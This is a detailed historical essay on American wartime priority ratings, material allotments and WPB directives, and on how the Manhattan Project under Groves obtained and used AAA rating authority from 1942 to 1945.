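# Wartime Priority Powers and the Manhattan Project

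## Industrial priorities in the United States, 1940 to mid-1942

During the Second World War, the United States government decided which orders factories filled first. The Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, had an unusual power to put its own orders ahead of others. Whether it could have finished the bomb in time without that power is open to dispute. The answer matters to a current argument that a private company or covert group would fail at an artificial intelligence project of similar importance because it could not command suppliers in this way.

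At the start of 1942 the bomb was still a research program under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for war science. By the summer its leaders were planning full-size factories. Some would separate the fissile isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and others would make plutonium using reactors and adjoining chemical works. Nobody had built such plants before, but much of what they needed was ordinary industrial supplies such as pumps, valves, motors, copper, steel and machine tools. Warships, merchant ships, aircraft and the new synthetic rubber plants needed the same things, often from the same makers. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration, reports that in 1942 merchant ships took steel from the Navy, the Navy took aluminum from aircraft, and the rubber program took valves from escort vessels and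 the oil industry.

The government could not rely on money alone to get valves. *Direct Controls*, a chapter from the war years, explains that large military orders set off a rush to hoard, so even very high government bids failed to secure supplies. Higher prices might have solved this eventually, "but wars are fought in the short run," so the government ranked the orders.

### What a rating obliged a manufacturer to do

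A priority rating (officials at the time wrote "preference rating") was a government mark on a purchase order that showed a manufacturer which orders to fill first. The Army and Navy Munitions Board (ANMB) was the joint military body that assigned ratings to Army and Navy contracts. Its *Priorities instructions* (1942), a manual of 18 February for the officers who placed and inspected contracts, gives the rules for military orders as they stood early in the war.

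With a few exceptions, a manufacturer had to accept a rated order even if doing so delayed or prevented deliveries already promised to customers with lower ratings or none. When delivery dates conflicted, rated orders went ahead of unrated ones, and higher ratings went ahead of lower ones. If two orders had the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date went first. If the dates also matched, the order that had held its rating longer went first.

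A higher-rated order took precedence only when this was necessary to meet its delivery date. If a plant could meet both dates, the holder of a highly rated order due in October could not displace a lower-rated order due in June. Every certificate therefore had to carry a specific date, and the board told firms not to honor one that asked for delivery "at once" or "as soon as possible."

A plant that had finished goods for an order rated A-10 or better could not give them to a later customer with a higher rating. The same rule protected work due for completion within 15 days. Neither protection applied against AA, the top rating in February 1942, so a customer with an AA rating could receive goods the plant had already made for someone else.

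The rating then passed down the supply chain. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) described ratings as working "from the top down," from the finished article to the raw material. A prime contractor, the firm that held the government contract, copied a standard certification onto its own purchase orders. Its suppliers did the same, down to the most remote supplier of materials for the contract. A rating on a destroyer could reach the valve maker, then the foundry that cast the valve bodies, then the copper refiner. At each step the buyer sent a copy to a military inspector, who was supposed to check that the quantities and dates matched what the contract needed.

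A rating passed down in this way covered only materials that physically went into the finished product. A contractor who needed machine tools or other capital equipment had to obtain a new certificate, and construction work had its own type of rating, called a project rating.

### A worked example

Suppose a valve plant can fill 10 orders a month, each order takes the same effort, and every customer wants delivery this month. The plant has 9 orders rated AA-1 and 4 with the lower rating AA-3. These quantities are invented, but both ratings were in use by the summer of 1942.

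The plant fills all 9 AA-1 orders and has room for one more. It uses that room for the AA-3 order with the earliest delivery date, and the other three wait. If 9 new AA-1 orders arrive every month, the plant fills one AA-3 order a month, and the last of those four customers gets its valves in the fourth month.

Suppose a plant has nine AA-1 orders and four AA-3 orders when a fourteenth order arrives, rated AAA. This was the highest rating of the war, and officials meant it for single orders that could not otherwise be delivered in time. The plant fills the AAA order first and then the nine AA-1 orders, which are delayed by at most a few days. It then has no capacity left, so all four AA-3 customers wait.

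Suppose instead that no new order arrives, but the last of the four AA-3 customers persuades an official to raise its existing order to AAA. That customer moves from the fourth month to the first, and the AA-3 customer who would have had the tenth place loses it. The plant still makes 10 orders' worth of valves. If 11 customers held AAA ratings, one of them would have to wait too, so the top rating helps only while few orders carry it.

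### The statutes and the agencies

Congress gradually gave the president the power to decide which orders industry filled first. Section 2(a) of the Act of 28 June 1940 let him put Army and Navy orders ahead of others. An amendment in 1941 extended the power to further defense orders, including those of friendly governments, and let him allocate scarce materials outright. In February 1942, the Army and Navy Munitions Board cited these two statutes, Public Laws 671 and 89, as its legal basis. Section 301 of the *Second War Powers Act, 1942*, which became law on 27 March 1942, restated the power and added criminal penalties.

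All of this authority belonged to the president, who had to delegate it, and Franklin Roosevelt was slow to do so. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, judges that no major belligerent was less prepared than the United States in 1939, and points out that the government took almost four years, from August 1939 to May 1943, to settle on its final supervisory agency.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the early mobilization agencies. In 1939 a War Resources Board of businessmen recommended a single all-powerful agency, but Roosevelt shelved the report and dissolved the board. The National Defense Advisory Commission followed in May 1940. The Office of Production Management (OPM) took over in January 1941 under two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. In August 1941 Roosevelt placed a Supply Priorities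 and Allocations Board above OPM, with the Sears executive Donald Nelson as executive director. Nelson carried out the decisions of a board that included Knudsen, while also giving orders to Knudsen's office.

Pearl Harbor ended this arrangement. On 16 January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency that controlled American industrial production until November 1945. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, another chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history, recounts that the WPB inherited the powers of both predecessors. Roosevelt vested those powers in Nelson personally, as chairman, and the other board members only gave advice.

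### How the WPB and the ANMB divided authority

The War and Navy Departments set up the ANMB in 1922, long before the WPB existed, to plan their purchasing together. The board traced its role in assigning ratings to a joint order of June 1940. After January 1942 it reported to the president through Nelson, who had formal authority to overrule it.

Nelson left contracting to the armed services and at once authorized the ANMB to rate all Army, Navy, Maritime Commission and Coast Guard procurement. The WPB handled the remaining applications, which reached as many as 130,000 a week by June 1942. Nelson told the Truman Committee, the Senate body that investigated war contracts, that a separate civilian buying organization would have been "dead wrong," and he feared that a takeover would slow production already running at $2.2 billion a month. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think he gave up the crucial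 tool for controlling production, but they doubt he had much choice, because the WPB lacked the staff to evaluate the volume of military contracts.

The Army and Navy Munitions Board (ANMB) was less of a joint body than its name suggests. The Navy kept some distance from it, the board stayed in the War Department, and *Defensive War* says it was in reality an agency of General Brehon Somervell's office. Somervell ran the Army's supply command, the Services of Supply, later renamed the Army Service Forces.

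Nelson's War Production Board (WPB) kept control of the highest ratings. A contracting officer could assign ratings from A-1-a to A-1-j without further approval, provided the item stood at that level in the current list of the Army and Navy Munitions Board (ANMB). Any higher rating needed the ANMB's specific approval, and an AA rating needed the approval of both boards. To request an AA rating, the officer applied to the ANMB, explaining the difficulty, the competing orders on the supplier's books and the remedies already tried. If the ANMB agreed, it passed the request to the WPB, which authorized each AA rating individually. Assigning one without that authority was illegal. These rules covered the contracts of several agencies, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which was then in charge of the bomb research. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the bomb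 project in September 1942, later obtained authority for the project to issue AAA ratings itself.

### Priorities inflation

A rating ranks an order without limiting how many others can hold the same rank, and from 1941 onward the upper ranks filled up. The result is called priorities inflation, in which a rating loses its value as more orders receive it.

The first priority scale, from the summer of 1940, had three letters, A, B and C, each with ten numbered grades. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the upward drift in ratings to the incentives of those who assigned them. An official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed if one ran late. Contractors, who passed ratings on to their own suppliers, had the same incentive. Inspectors were supposed to catch overuse, but the rules let contractors apply their ratings to any materials they judged necessary for the job.

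When too many orders were rated A-1, officials split the grade into A-1-a through A-1-j. Landon-Lane and Rockoff date the split to November 1941, but it may have come earlier, because the ANMB's list of 20 August 1941, as later amended, already used the lettered grades. By February 1942 the scale had thirty grades: AA, A-1-a to A-1-k, A-2 to A-10, BB, and B-1 to B-8. Each new grade distinguished urgent orders only until it also filled, so officials later divided AA into a numbered series beginning with AA-1 and added AAA above it.

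The upper part of the priority scale was already crowded before the United States entered the war. In November 1941, orders rated A-1 to A-10 took 97.5 percent of the copper available for allocation. The Office of Production Management applied that rate to the expected 1942 supply of 1,752,000 short tons and found that 44,000 tons would be left for everyone else. The country had used about a million tons in 1940. The A ratings covered locomotives, mining machinery, farm equipment and health supplies as well as weapons, so a manufacturer with an A rating was competing with nearly every other serious user of copper in the country.

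The crowding stemmed from confusion about what a priority was. *Coordinating the War Agencies* distinguishes several meanings of the word. Broadly, setting priorities means deciding how much of the nation's steel, for example, should go to destroyers, merchant ships, or allies. Narrowly, it means telling a copper producer whom to supply and in what quantity. These narrower instructions work only if someone has already divided the supply among the broad uses and kept the orders within each share. The WPB's Requirements Committee divided scarce materials among the claimants every quarter, but the officers who issued ratings did not keep within its figures, and ratings had no expiry date. Because holders of high ratings could together claim more material than existed, people in Washington began calling a rating a "hunting license."

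### The Production Requirements Plan

OPM had already seen that ratings alone were not enough, so it attached quantities to them. Under the Production Requirements Plan, a manufacturer reported every quarter what it was making and for whom, the ratings on its orders, its stocks, and the scarce materials it expected to need. Officials in Washington would add up the reports, compare the total for each metal with the supply, cut the requests to fit, and authorize each plant to buy a stated amount. This would keep a plant that was short of copper from holding steel it could not use.

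A few firms used the plan voluntarily from December 1941. The rating system had broken down by the spring of 1942, and on 2 June the WPB made the plan compulsory from the third quarter for the metal-using industries, about 30,000 plants.

*Defensive War* describes the doubts that critics inside the WPB and in the services had from the outset. Makers of components seldom knew where their products would end up, so they could not say which program their copper served. A plant whose report went astray might have to close even if it made a vital bombsight part. Critics also worried that contracts for new programs would get little metal, because officials would divide it according to the orders already on producers' books. The plan's defenders answered that new contracts would bring new allotments and that the WPB would hold back a large reserve for emergencies. They also expected the first few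 quarters to go badly. The Army and the ANMB had an interest in the dispute, since a successful plan would have replaced the rating system they had built.

The worry about new programs seems to me-too claims like the bomb project's an especially fair one, since

[Correction: the unfinished sentence just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues from here.]

The worry about new programs was reasonable for an effort like the bomb project, which had few orders with suppliers in mid-1942 and was about to place many more.

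The plan was a disappointment. Novick, Anshen and Truppner, cited by Landon-Lane and Rockoff, wrote in 1949 that this was because the WPB assigned too few people to run it, gave them too little time to organize, and faced opposition from its own staff. In November 1942 the WPB announced a successor, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminum.

### The feasibility dispute

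No method of allocating metal could help if the armed services had ordered more than the country could make. In the first six months of 1942 they placed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the economy had ever produced in a year.

The WPB's Planning Committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, had raised the problem at its first meeting on 20 February. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record an estimate that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, while schedules had climbed to $47 billion. Nelson still decided to aim for $47 billion. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, puts the services' programs for 1942 at about $60 billion. The two totals probably cover different sets of programs, but both exceed the $40 billion estimate.

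Supporters of high targets thought the targets spurred effort, and when materials ran short, generals and admirals wanted civilian production cut first. The planners replied that impossible targets did harm. Factories got ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones, so finished parts sat waiting for missing ones. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while escort vessels went short. During the summer and fall, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

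Landon-Lane and Rockoff are less inclined to blame poor control for the slow start. They argue that new factories take time to build and that munitions might have arrived late under any system. That may well be right about the national total, but poor control could still have delayed a builder who needed one particular pump.

The planners' estimate of total output was close. Industry exceeded their theoretical maximum for 1942 by about 10 percent but still fell far short of $60 billion. In October, Nathan's committee reported that the 1943 programs, at $115 billion, were impossible to meet, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise them. The Army had set its own 1942 supply program at $62 billion in February. On 12 November it cut the figure to $31 billion, roughly what it received that year.

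## How the project obtained AAA authority, June to December 1942

In a report of 13 June 1942, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, proposed building plants to make an atomic bomb. Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, endorsed the plan, and President Roosevelt approved it. Scientists had four possible ways of making the explosive and could not yet tell which would work.

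The Manhattan District (1947), the Army Corps of Engineers organization that ran the bomb project, reprinted two of Bush's recommendations on priority in the priorities volume of its official history. He wanted the highest priority for whichever plant or plants showed the most promise and whose demand for critical materials would do the least harm to other urgent programs, but only once detailed designs were far enough along. Officials would rate the remaining plants later, after comparing their lists of materials with the needs of other urgent programs. The designs were not ready in June, so Roosevelt's approval did not yet entitle any plant to a top rating.

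The scientists had been just as careful in May, when the S-1 committee, which advised Bush on uranium, backed an all-out program if the urgency of having the bombs justified one. James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired the committee. In 1965 the writer Stephane Groueff showed him a record of the May meeting, and in the transcript, the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, Conant kept returning to the word "if." He thought only the president could make that judgment, because only the president had the facts to weigh an untried weapon against the men and materials it would take from the rest of the war. Conant did not know whether Roosevelt had done so.

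### An ordinary construction rating

The Army gave the building work to Colonel James Marshall of the Corps of Engineers, who had been running military construction in New York State and Pennsylvania. In the Nuclear Museum's *Colonel James C. Marshall’s Interview*, also from 1965, he recalled the June evening when General Wilhelm Styer, General Somervell's deputy at the Services of Supply, handed him the project's file of five or six sheets. The papers put the cost of plants for all four methods at about $90 million. Marshall did not believe it, having just worked on a single TNT plant in Pennsylvania whose cost had grown to $128 million.

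His doubts were justified, because Bush had badly underestimated how much the project would need when he proposed in June to spare other urgent programs. By December, Bush's own construction estimates for three of the methods and for heavy water plants totaled $280 million.

In July, Marshall's deputy, Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols, asked the ANMB for a "blanket preference rating," a base rating for all the project's orders. The board verbally approved AA-3 on about 13 July. Nichols confirmed the request in a letter of 23 July to Colonel Joseph Phillips, who authorized the rating the same day. The Manhattan District's history gives the date as 25 July in two parts and 23 July in a third, but the letter and the reply are both dated 23 July. Nichols wrote to Phillips at the ANMB, but Phillips signed his reply as head of the priorities branch in Somervell's Services of Supply. This supports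 the Bureau of the Budget's remark that the board was really an agency of Somervell's office.

The project's AA-3 rating was similar to the one war construction projects generally received in 1942, and the project's leaders saw some advantage in looking ordinary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred construction from receiving AA-1 or AA-2 because they wanted those ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, synthetic rubber and high-octane gasoline. At a busy plant, the bomb project's orders would therefore wait behind all orders for those programs.

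### Why the Army brought in Groves

Marshall could not get a higher priority for scarce materials that summer. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes this partly to poor coordination. Bush had arranged the transfer to the Army, but nobody was responsible for settling disagreements between the S-1 committee and the officers, which complicated their attempts to raise the priority.

Secrecy must have made it harder for Marshall, a colonel, to ask for an exception to a rule of the Joint Chiefs, because he could not explain what he was building. Styer told him that only a handful of people knew about the project, and Marshall had orders to tell General Eugene Reybold, the Chief of Engineers and his nominal superior, only how much money he needed. Most wartime fights over priorities were open arguments about guns against ships or ships against aircraft, but the bomb's supporters, Conant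 said in the Nuclear Museum interview, had to ask for priority "almost entirely on faith."

Conant believed that Marshall lost the leadership because of this failure. As he remembered it, Styer decided to bring in Leslie Groves when the project was about to stall for lack of priority ratings. Conant said "I think" more than once and told Groueff to check with Groves. He disclaimed nearly all his other memories of 1942 in the interview, but he was sure he remembered the struggle over priorities.

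Others gave different reasons for Groves's appointment. Marshall had delayed buying the production site in Tennessee to study it further, while the scientists wanted it at once. In the Nuclear Museum interview, Marshall said the reason was rank. Bush needed a general for the committee that would oversee the project, Styer wanted to be free of the job, and Groves, who had been handling the project's Washington liaison as a colonel, was about to become a brigadier general. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves complained that nobody made the major decisions before he arrived, because the project was "in the hands of a committee."

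These reasons are compatible. A slow site purchase and a low rating would both have looked to Bush like a lack of drive. Groves's first actions give some support to Conant. He took over on 17 September, sent Nichols to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore on the 18th, and went to see Donald Nelson, chairman of the WPB, about ratings on the 19th. Marshall stayed on under him as District Engineer, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District.

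### The meeting with Nelson

The story of that meeting comes from Groves's side. In the account from Y-12, the government plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that began as part of the project, Groves had already written the letter he wanted and put it in front of Nelson to sign. When Nelson resisted, Groves told him that he would go to Roosevelt. *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, says that when Nelson refused, Groves threatened to tell the president that the project had to be canceled because the WPB would not support it, and Nelson gave way.

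Nelson had good reason to refuse. The WPB had been approving even AA ratings one at a time, and Groves wanted an Army engineer in the field to issue a still higher rating on his own judgment, for a purpose that few people were allowed to know. But Nelson got his powers directly from the president, who had approved the bomb project. If Groves did make the threat, Nelson would have found it hard to ignore.

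Nelson's letter of 19 September, which the Army quoted a week later as a single sentence, shows no sign of a quarrel. He wrote that he was "in full accord with the prompt delegation of power" by the ANMB, through Groves, to the District Engineer. The power was to assign AAA, "or whatever lesser rating will be sufficient," to items that the District Engineer believed could not otherwise arrive in time for the work to succeed.

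The letter's wording is consistent with Groves having drafted it, since he got nearly everything he could have wanted, but it is equally consistent with Nelson having been willing. In January 1944, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, reminded Nelson that in September 1942 he had agreed that he was "fully convinced" of the project's need for the utmost help with priorities. Patterson was asking Nelson for another favor at the time, so he had good reason to put it politely. Conant, who was not there, supposed in 1965 that Groves had needed to go over somebody's head. The threat is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the letter.

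The letter shows that Nelson consented to the ANMB delegating the power to the District Engineer, who was still Colonel Marshall in September 1942.

### The authorization of 26 September

A week later the Services of Supply turned Nelson's sentence into an authority that Groves could use. Brigadier General Theron Weaver, director of its Resources Division, signed the letter to Groves on Somervell's behalf. The letter used Nelson's language but added limits, and the Manhattan District reprinted it in full.

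He authorized AAA, or a lower rating if that would do, for items that could not otherwise arrive in time to complete the project. An officer had to conclude that a particular item, such as a pump or transformer, would arrive too late under the project's AA-3 rating. The officer could not raise the rating on everything the project bought. The decision rested on the District Engineer's opinion, so no other agency had to agree beforehand that the item was urgent.

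Weaver then withdrew part of Nelson's offer. He excluded AA-1 and AA-2 from the "lesser ratings" because the Joint Chiefs had barred their use for construction. If an order would arrive too late on AA-3 but in time on AA-1, the District therefore had to use AAA, which delayed more of other people's work than necessary. Groves made this argument in February 1943, and the Army then let him issue AA-1 ratings too.

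Groves also had to take care that AAA ratings did not "unnecessarily nor unduly" hold back programs that the Joint Chiefs had rated highly, such as landing craft and aircraft. Weaver set no figure for how much delay would be undue, but he plainly accepted some, since a AAA order at a full plant always delays other orders.

Finally, the District Engineer had to send the Services of Supply a written report of each AAA rating within 24 hours, with a reasonable statement of the facts that made it necessary. Weaver's staff would check these reports in the same way as ordinary requests for AAA. Ordinary applicants had to wait for approval, but the District reported a rating after issuing it, by which time the manufacturer might already have rearranged his schedule. Weaver's letter contained no procedure for canceling a rating that failed the check.

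The WPB also wanted a detailed justification in every case, which the project could not supply without revealing what the equipment was for. Project officers and the WPB compromised by agreeing that only Lieutenant Colonel Allan Johnson, head of the District's Washington Liaison Office, would issue AAA ratings. The Corps of Engineers had set up his office in August, and it began issuing ratings in October. Johnson kept in constant touch with the priorities chiefs of the WPB and the Army's supply command, and reported each rating to both within 24 hours. The Manhattan District called this delegation the only one of its kind.

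The project as a whole never had a AAA rating. The best evidence comes from Groves, who wrote to Weaver on 7 February 1943 that the overall project carried AA-3, and that the District Engineer had special authority to give AAA to items he could not otherwise get in time. The base rating later rose to AA-2X and then to AA-1. Popular accounts often mistakenly give the whole project a AAA rating. In *Groves takes command*, for example, Groves asks for and gets the highest rating "for the Manhattan District."

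In the fall of 1942, the project's ordinary purchase orders carried an AA-3 rating, and suppliers did not have to give them priority over other AA-3 orders. It is easy to assume, wrongly, that every order carried AAA, because Roosevelt and his advisers did come to place the bomb above every other war program. If every order had carried AAA, the project would have had no way to tell suppliers which of its own orders mattered most. It would also have received nails and lumber ahead of the aircraft and landing craft programs.

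### Eberstadt's warning

Ferdinand Eberstadt, a New York investment banker, had chaired the ANMB and moved to the WPB as a vice chairman that September. He warned Groves not to misuse the AAA authority, according to a letter that Conant wrote to Bush in the autumn of 1942 and read aloud to Groueff in the Nuclear Museum interview. "It is clear the priority is not as sweet as we had imagined," Conant wrote, adding that Groves would do the best he could within the limits Eberstadt had set.

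Conant's disappointment makes sense if he had expected a top rating for the whole project. Groves had won permission to use AAA only for individual orders that were held up, supervised by officials who were protecting everyone else's orders. Conant later considered AAA indispensable, but he did not see it that way that fall.

"But what constitutes misuse?" he asked in 1965. Weaver's letter gave only a partial answer, which was that AAA should not be used where a lower permitted rating would be enough, or in a way that needlessly delayed a Joint Chiefs program. Groves had to judge other cases for himself. He told Weaver in February 1943 that the District had used the authority "with extreme caution," always with a specified delivery date and with proper regard for other programs. He was asking for wider authority in the same letter, so this is hardly an independent assessment. Eberstadt had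 good reason for the warning, since priorities inflation had already devalued the ratings below AAA.

### Roosevelt's direction of December 1942

By late 1942 the project was ready to order full-size plants. Groves now reported to a Military Policy Committee, which Stimson and others had set up on 23 September with Bush as chairman. In November a group of industrial engineers reviewed the whole project and advised building a full-scale diffusion plant for uranium-235 and a set of reactors for plutonium at once.

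Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which he signed for the committee on 15 December, went to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall for approval. In June, physicists had expected a bomb to need 5 to 10 kilograms of explosive material. By December, they thought that nothing under about 15 kilograms would explode and that an efficient bomb would take 25, which meant bigger plants. Bush had also hoped in June to cut the four methods to one or two within six months, but three were still in contention.

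His June scheme of giving the best plant the top rating and letting the others wait no longer worked, because he did not know which plant was best. So he asked for "the highest priorities and allocations" of materials, equipment and personnel for the whole program. He estimated that the program would cost about $400 million, including operation, of which the Army had so far provided $85 million.

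Bush estimated that if construction began immediately with the highest priorities, the project had an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the planned rate of one a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Without those priorities, he thought it "absolutely impossible" to predict a date. He warned that the accumulating delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war.

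Bush was well informed, but he was also asking for something. He did not estimate how many months a lower priority would delay the project, or separate the effect of losing AAA from that of losing the other help he wanted. According to Atomic Archive, Groves had prepared the draft report for the president, so the argument may not have been Bush's alone. Groves, who would use the powers, probably helped explain why the project could not do without them.

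Roosevelt approved the program in the last week of December, on the 28th according to Atomic Archive and on the 26th according to Patterson's 1944 letter to Nelson. Patterson wrote that the president had "again directed" that the program receive the highest priority and allocations of material, equipment and personnel. Apart from the word "again," this is almost exactly what Bush had recommended.

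The direction set the bomb's priority among the country's war programs, and Groves and Patterson could cite it whenever another agency objected. But it did not change the priority rating on the project's purchase orders. Six weeks later Groves wrote to Weaver that the project still had an AA-3 rating, and that this was too low to get many of its larger orders delivered in time.

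## How ratings, allotments and directives worked for the project, 1943 to 1945

By early 1943 the Manhattan District could use an AAA rating to move a single order to the front of a factory's queue. But it still needed steel and copper, and during 1943 the WPB stopped letting ratings change the order of work at many factories. The District therefore came to rely on several other instruments as well.

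A hypothetical order shows how ratings, allotments and directives worked together. At the beginning of June 1944, a contractor building part of the Oak Ridge works orders 50 pumps, which must arrive by 1 September. The steps are the ones the Manhattan District recorded in its procedures and official history.

### From purchase order to AAA rating

An order first got the project's base rating, which was AA-2X in early June 1944. The Area Engineer, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District's work at one site or in one region, could assign this rating without asking anyone.

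Officers tried to avoid factory queues, for instance by splitting a large order into small ones that several dealers could fill from stock. In the pump example, once the maker has the order, the District asks him whether he can deliver by 1 September. If he can, the only remaining work is to check on progress. But suppose the pumps have to be made specially, and the maker says that with an AA-2X rating they will be ready in December.

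When local officers requested a higher rating, they had to follow the instructions that Colonel Marshall, the District Engineer, had given in a letter of 16 October 1942. They had to give a delivery date no earlier than the work required, name the other suppliers they had tried, and explain why substitutes or used equipment would not do. The request form also had a space for listing the other orders that would be delayed at the supplier's plant, and by how long.

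Marshall wanted the District to request the lowest rating that would work, and only for the item causing the trouble. It was not to seek a higher rating for a whole engine when it needed only a bolt. If a pump maker were short only of bearings, for example, the District should request a higher rating for the bearings and leave the pumps at AA-2X. Marshall added that the authority to issue special ratings was no excuse for applying for them.

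Requests for AA-1 and AAA ratings went to the Washington Liaison Office, which kept control of both. Its head, Lieutenant Colonel Johnson, answered to the District Engineer for routine administration and to Groves for policy and special problems. The District listed 16 officers and two civilians among the office's key staff during the war. Some handled orders for a single process, such as the electromagnetic separation of uranium, and others worked near big suppliers. One officer covered General Electric in Schenectady from June 1944.

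If the office approved, the pump maker received a certificate with the new rating and moved the order up in its production schedule. Officers continued to visit a plant afterward. They pressed its suppliers to deliver, helped it find workers, arranged air shipment and clarified confusing specifications, and they occasionally gave talks to the workers.

### The General Electric order

Marshall's rule about the lowest sufficient rating was hard to follow at first, because the September 1942 authorization ruled out AA-1. If AA-2X was too low for an order, the District had to use AAA. The problem with lacking a rating in between became clear early in 1943, during negotiations with General Electric.

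The project wanted about $5 million worth of equipment from five General Electric plants, where more than 80 percent of the orders carried AA-1 ratings. Groves told General Weaver on 7 February that the company could not even schedule delivery of an AA-3 order. Most of the remaining orders were probably also ahead of the project's, because they either ranked above AA-3 or were AA-3 orders with earlier dates. Any new AA-1 order would also have gone ahead, and General Electric could not promise a delivery date without knowing how much more AA-1 work was coming.

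AA-2X was also below AA-1, so the District had to use AAA for a large part of the order. That put the project's equipment ahead of all the AA-1 work in the five plants, including work that was due sooner. With an AA-1 rating, the plants would have scheduled the equipment among their other AA-1 orders by delivery date.

Groves called AAA "excessive" for such orders, and he expected to place at least $20 million worth of them over the next three or four months. He was asking for wider powers, but he was right under the existing rules.

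Weaver agreed on 12 February. The District could now assign AA-1 and AA-2X to individual orders, as it already did with AAA, as long as it used the lowest of the three ratings that would do. Groves had also asked to report weekly instead of after every rating. Weaver accepted this but wanted copies of the certificates every day. The change may have come too late for the General Electric order, since the District later recorded that it had to raise that order to AAA to get the equipment on time.

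### Why a higher base rating did not move the project up

The WPB raised the project's base rating to AA-2X on 22 March 1943 and to AA-1 on 1 July 1944, both times at Groves's request. The second increase put the project nominally just below AAA.

The Manhattan District gained much less from its rating increases than it might seem, because other construction projects received them at the same time. If every builder waiting for pumps goes from AA-3 to AA-2X, their order in the queue doesn't change. The project moved ahead only of work that stayed at the old rating. The increases were still worth having, since the project would have lost ground if it had stayed at AA-3 while the others rose, but they mostly made up for priorities inflation. The District still had to pick out the orders that mattered and get higher priority for them.

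### Steel, copper and aluminum

A high rating could get a pump maker to start work, but he also needed metal. From 1943, the Controlled Materials Plan allotted steel, copper and aluminum. The plan began on a trial basis in April and became compulsory in July. Other materials stayed under the priority system.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan*, instructions for industry dated 14 November 1942, told manufacturers to begin by drawing up a bill of materials, which listed the metal needed for one finished item, including scrap. They also gave the lead time, the number of months between the arrival of the metal and the delivery of the finished item. For example, if each pump contains 900 pounds of steel and machining removes another 100 pounds, the bill lists 1,000 pounds, and 50 pumps need 25 tons. If the pumps take two months to make and are due on 1 September, the steel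 must arrive by 1 July.

These figures went up to a claimant agency, a government body that requested metal for its own programs. The November 1942 plan had seven claimants. In a 1943 account of production controls, the U.S. Naval Institute listed fourteen, among them the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Rubber Director. The Manhattan District was not on the list. As part of the Army, it would have drawn on the War Department's share.

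Each claimant sent its total needs for the coming quarter to the WPB, where the Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that the requests always exceeded the supply. The committee gave each claimant an allotment, and the claimant had to cut its programs to fit.

Allotments of metal then passed back down the same chain. The claimant divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each share a number, which worked like a ration ticket. A contractor passed part of his share on to the pump maker, who put the number on his order for steel. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB. Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

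This was the route for Class A products, which were usually made for one government program. Class B products were standard goods that many factories sold in small lots to all sorts of customers. Their makers could not tell which program each sale served, so they got their metal directly from the WPB.

Allotments, unlike ratings, could run out, because a claimant had only its quarterly steel to give out. The plan did not settle which order a factory should make first, and only a priority could do that. The U.S. Naval Institute gave the example of a valve maker who could not fill his orders for destroyer escorts and synthetic rubber plants at the same time, even though both were carefully scheduled.

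The plan suited a program that knew what it would build, but the Manhattan District was often designing, ordering and building parts of the same plant at once. It might switch in the middle of a quarter to a design that used more of one metal and less of another. It kept running out of some metals while returning others unused at the end of the quarter. The District asked for emergency allotments to cover the shortages and reported that it could always get what it needed.

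That was a considerable privilege when the claimants as a group were getting less than they asked for. The extra metal must have come from a reserve or someone else's share. Forecasting became less of a problem in May 1944, when the WPB introduced blanket allotments for construction projects generally and dropped the detailed accounting.

### Frozen schedules

Our pump maker now has steel and, let us say, a AAA rating. He may still be unable to move the order.

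Moving an order forward disrupted work already under way at a factory, and the WPB wanted to limit the lost production. In February 1943 it began to freeze the schedules for certain critical items, so that no rating could change them for a fixed period. An order could get its place in the schedule in two ways. For some items, the buyer applied to the WPB for permission to purchase, and the approved application showed a delivery date. At some critical plants, the WPB froze the orders in the sequence in which they had arrived.

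So the AAA ratings that Groves had won the power to issue in September 1942 did not work on a frozen schedule. If the frozen date was early enough, the District left it alone. If the date was too late, because construction had got ahead of its timetable or the project had ordered too late, the District needed a directive, a written WPB instruction to a named manufacturer that overrode its existing schedule. The District could issue a AAA rating itself, but it had to ask the WPB for a directive.

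### What a directive did

On 4 January 1945 the WPB sent a directive to the Automatic Transportation Company of Chicago, which made industrial trucks. The company was due to build a truck for the West Virginia Pulp and Paper Company in February and one of the same model for the Clinton Engineer Works, as the Oak Ridge site was called, in March. The WPB told it to swap the two deliveries, so the project got its truck a month earlier and the paper company waited an extra month.

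Other directives took over much more of a factory's work. On 5 October 1944 the WPB ordered the Weston Electrical Instrument Corporation of Newark to deliver everything it still owed to three of the project's contractors, regardless of ratings, regulations and its other orders. Weston had some say in the directive, which used delivery dates the company had given at meetings with officials over the previous two days.

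The WPB told Weston not to extend the directive to its own suppliers. Unlike a rating, a directive did not pass down the supply chain, so if Weston was short of a part, the District had to deal with the part maker separately.

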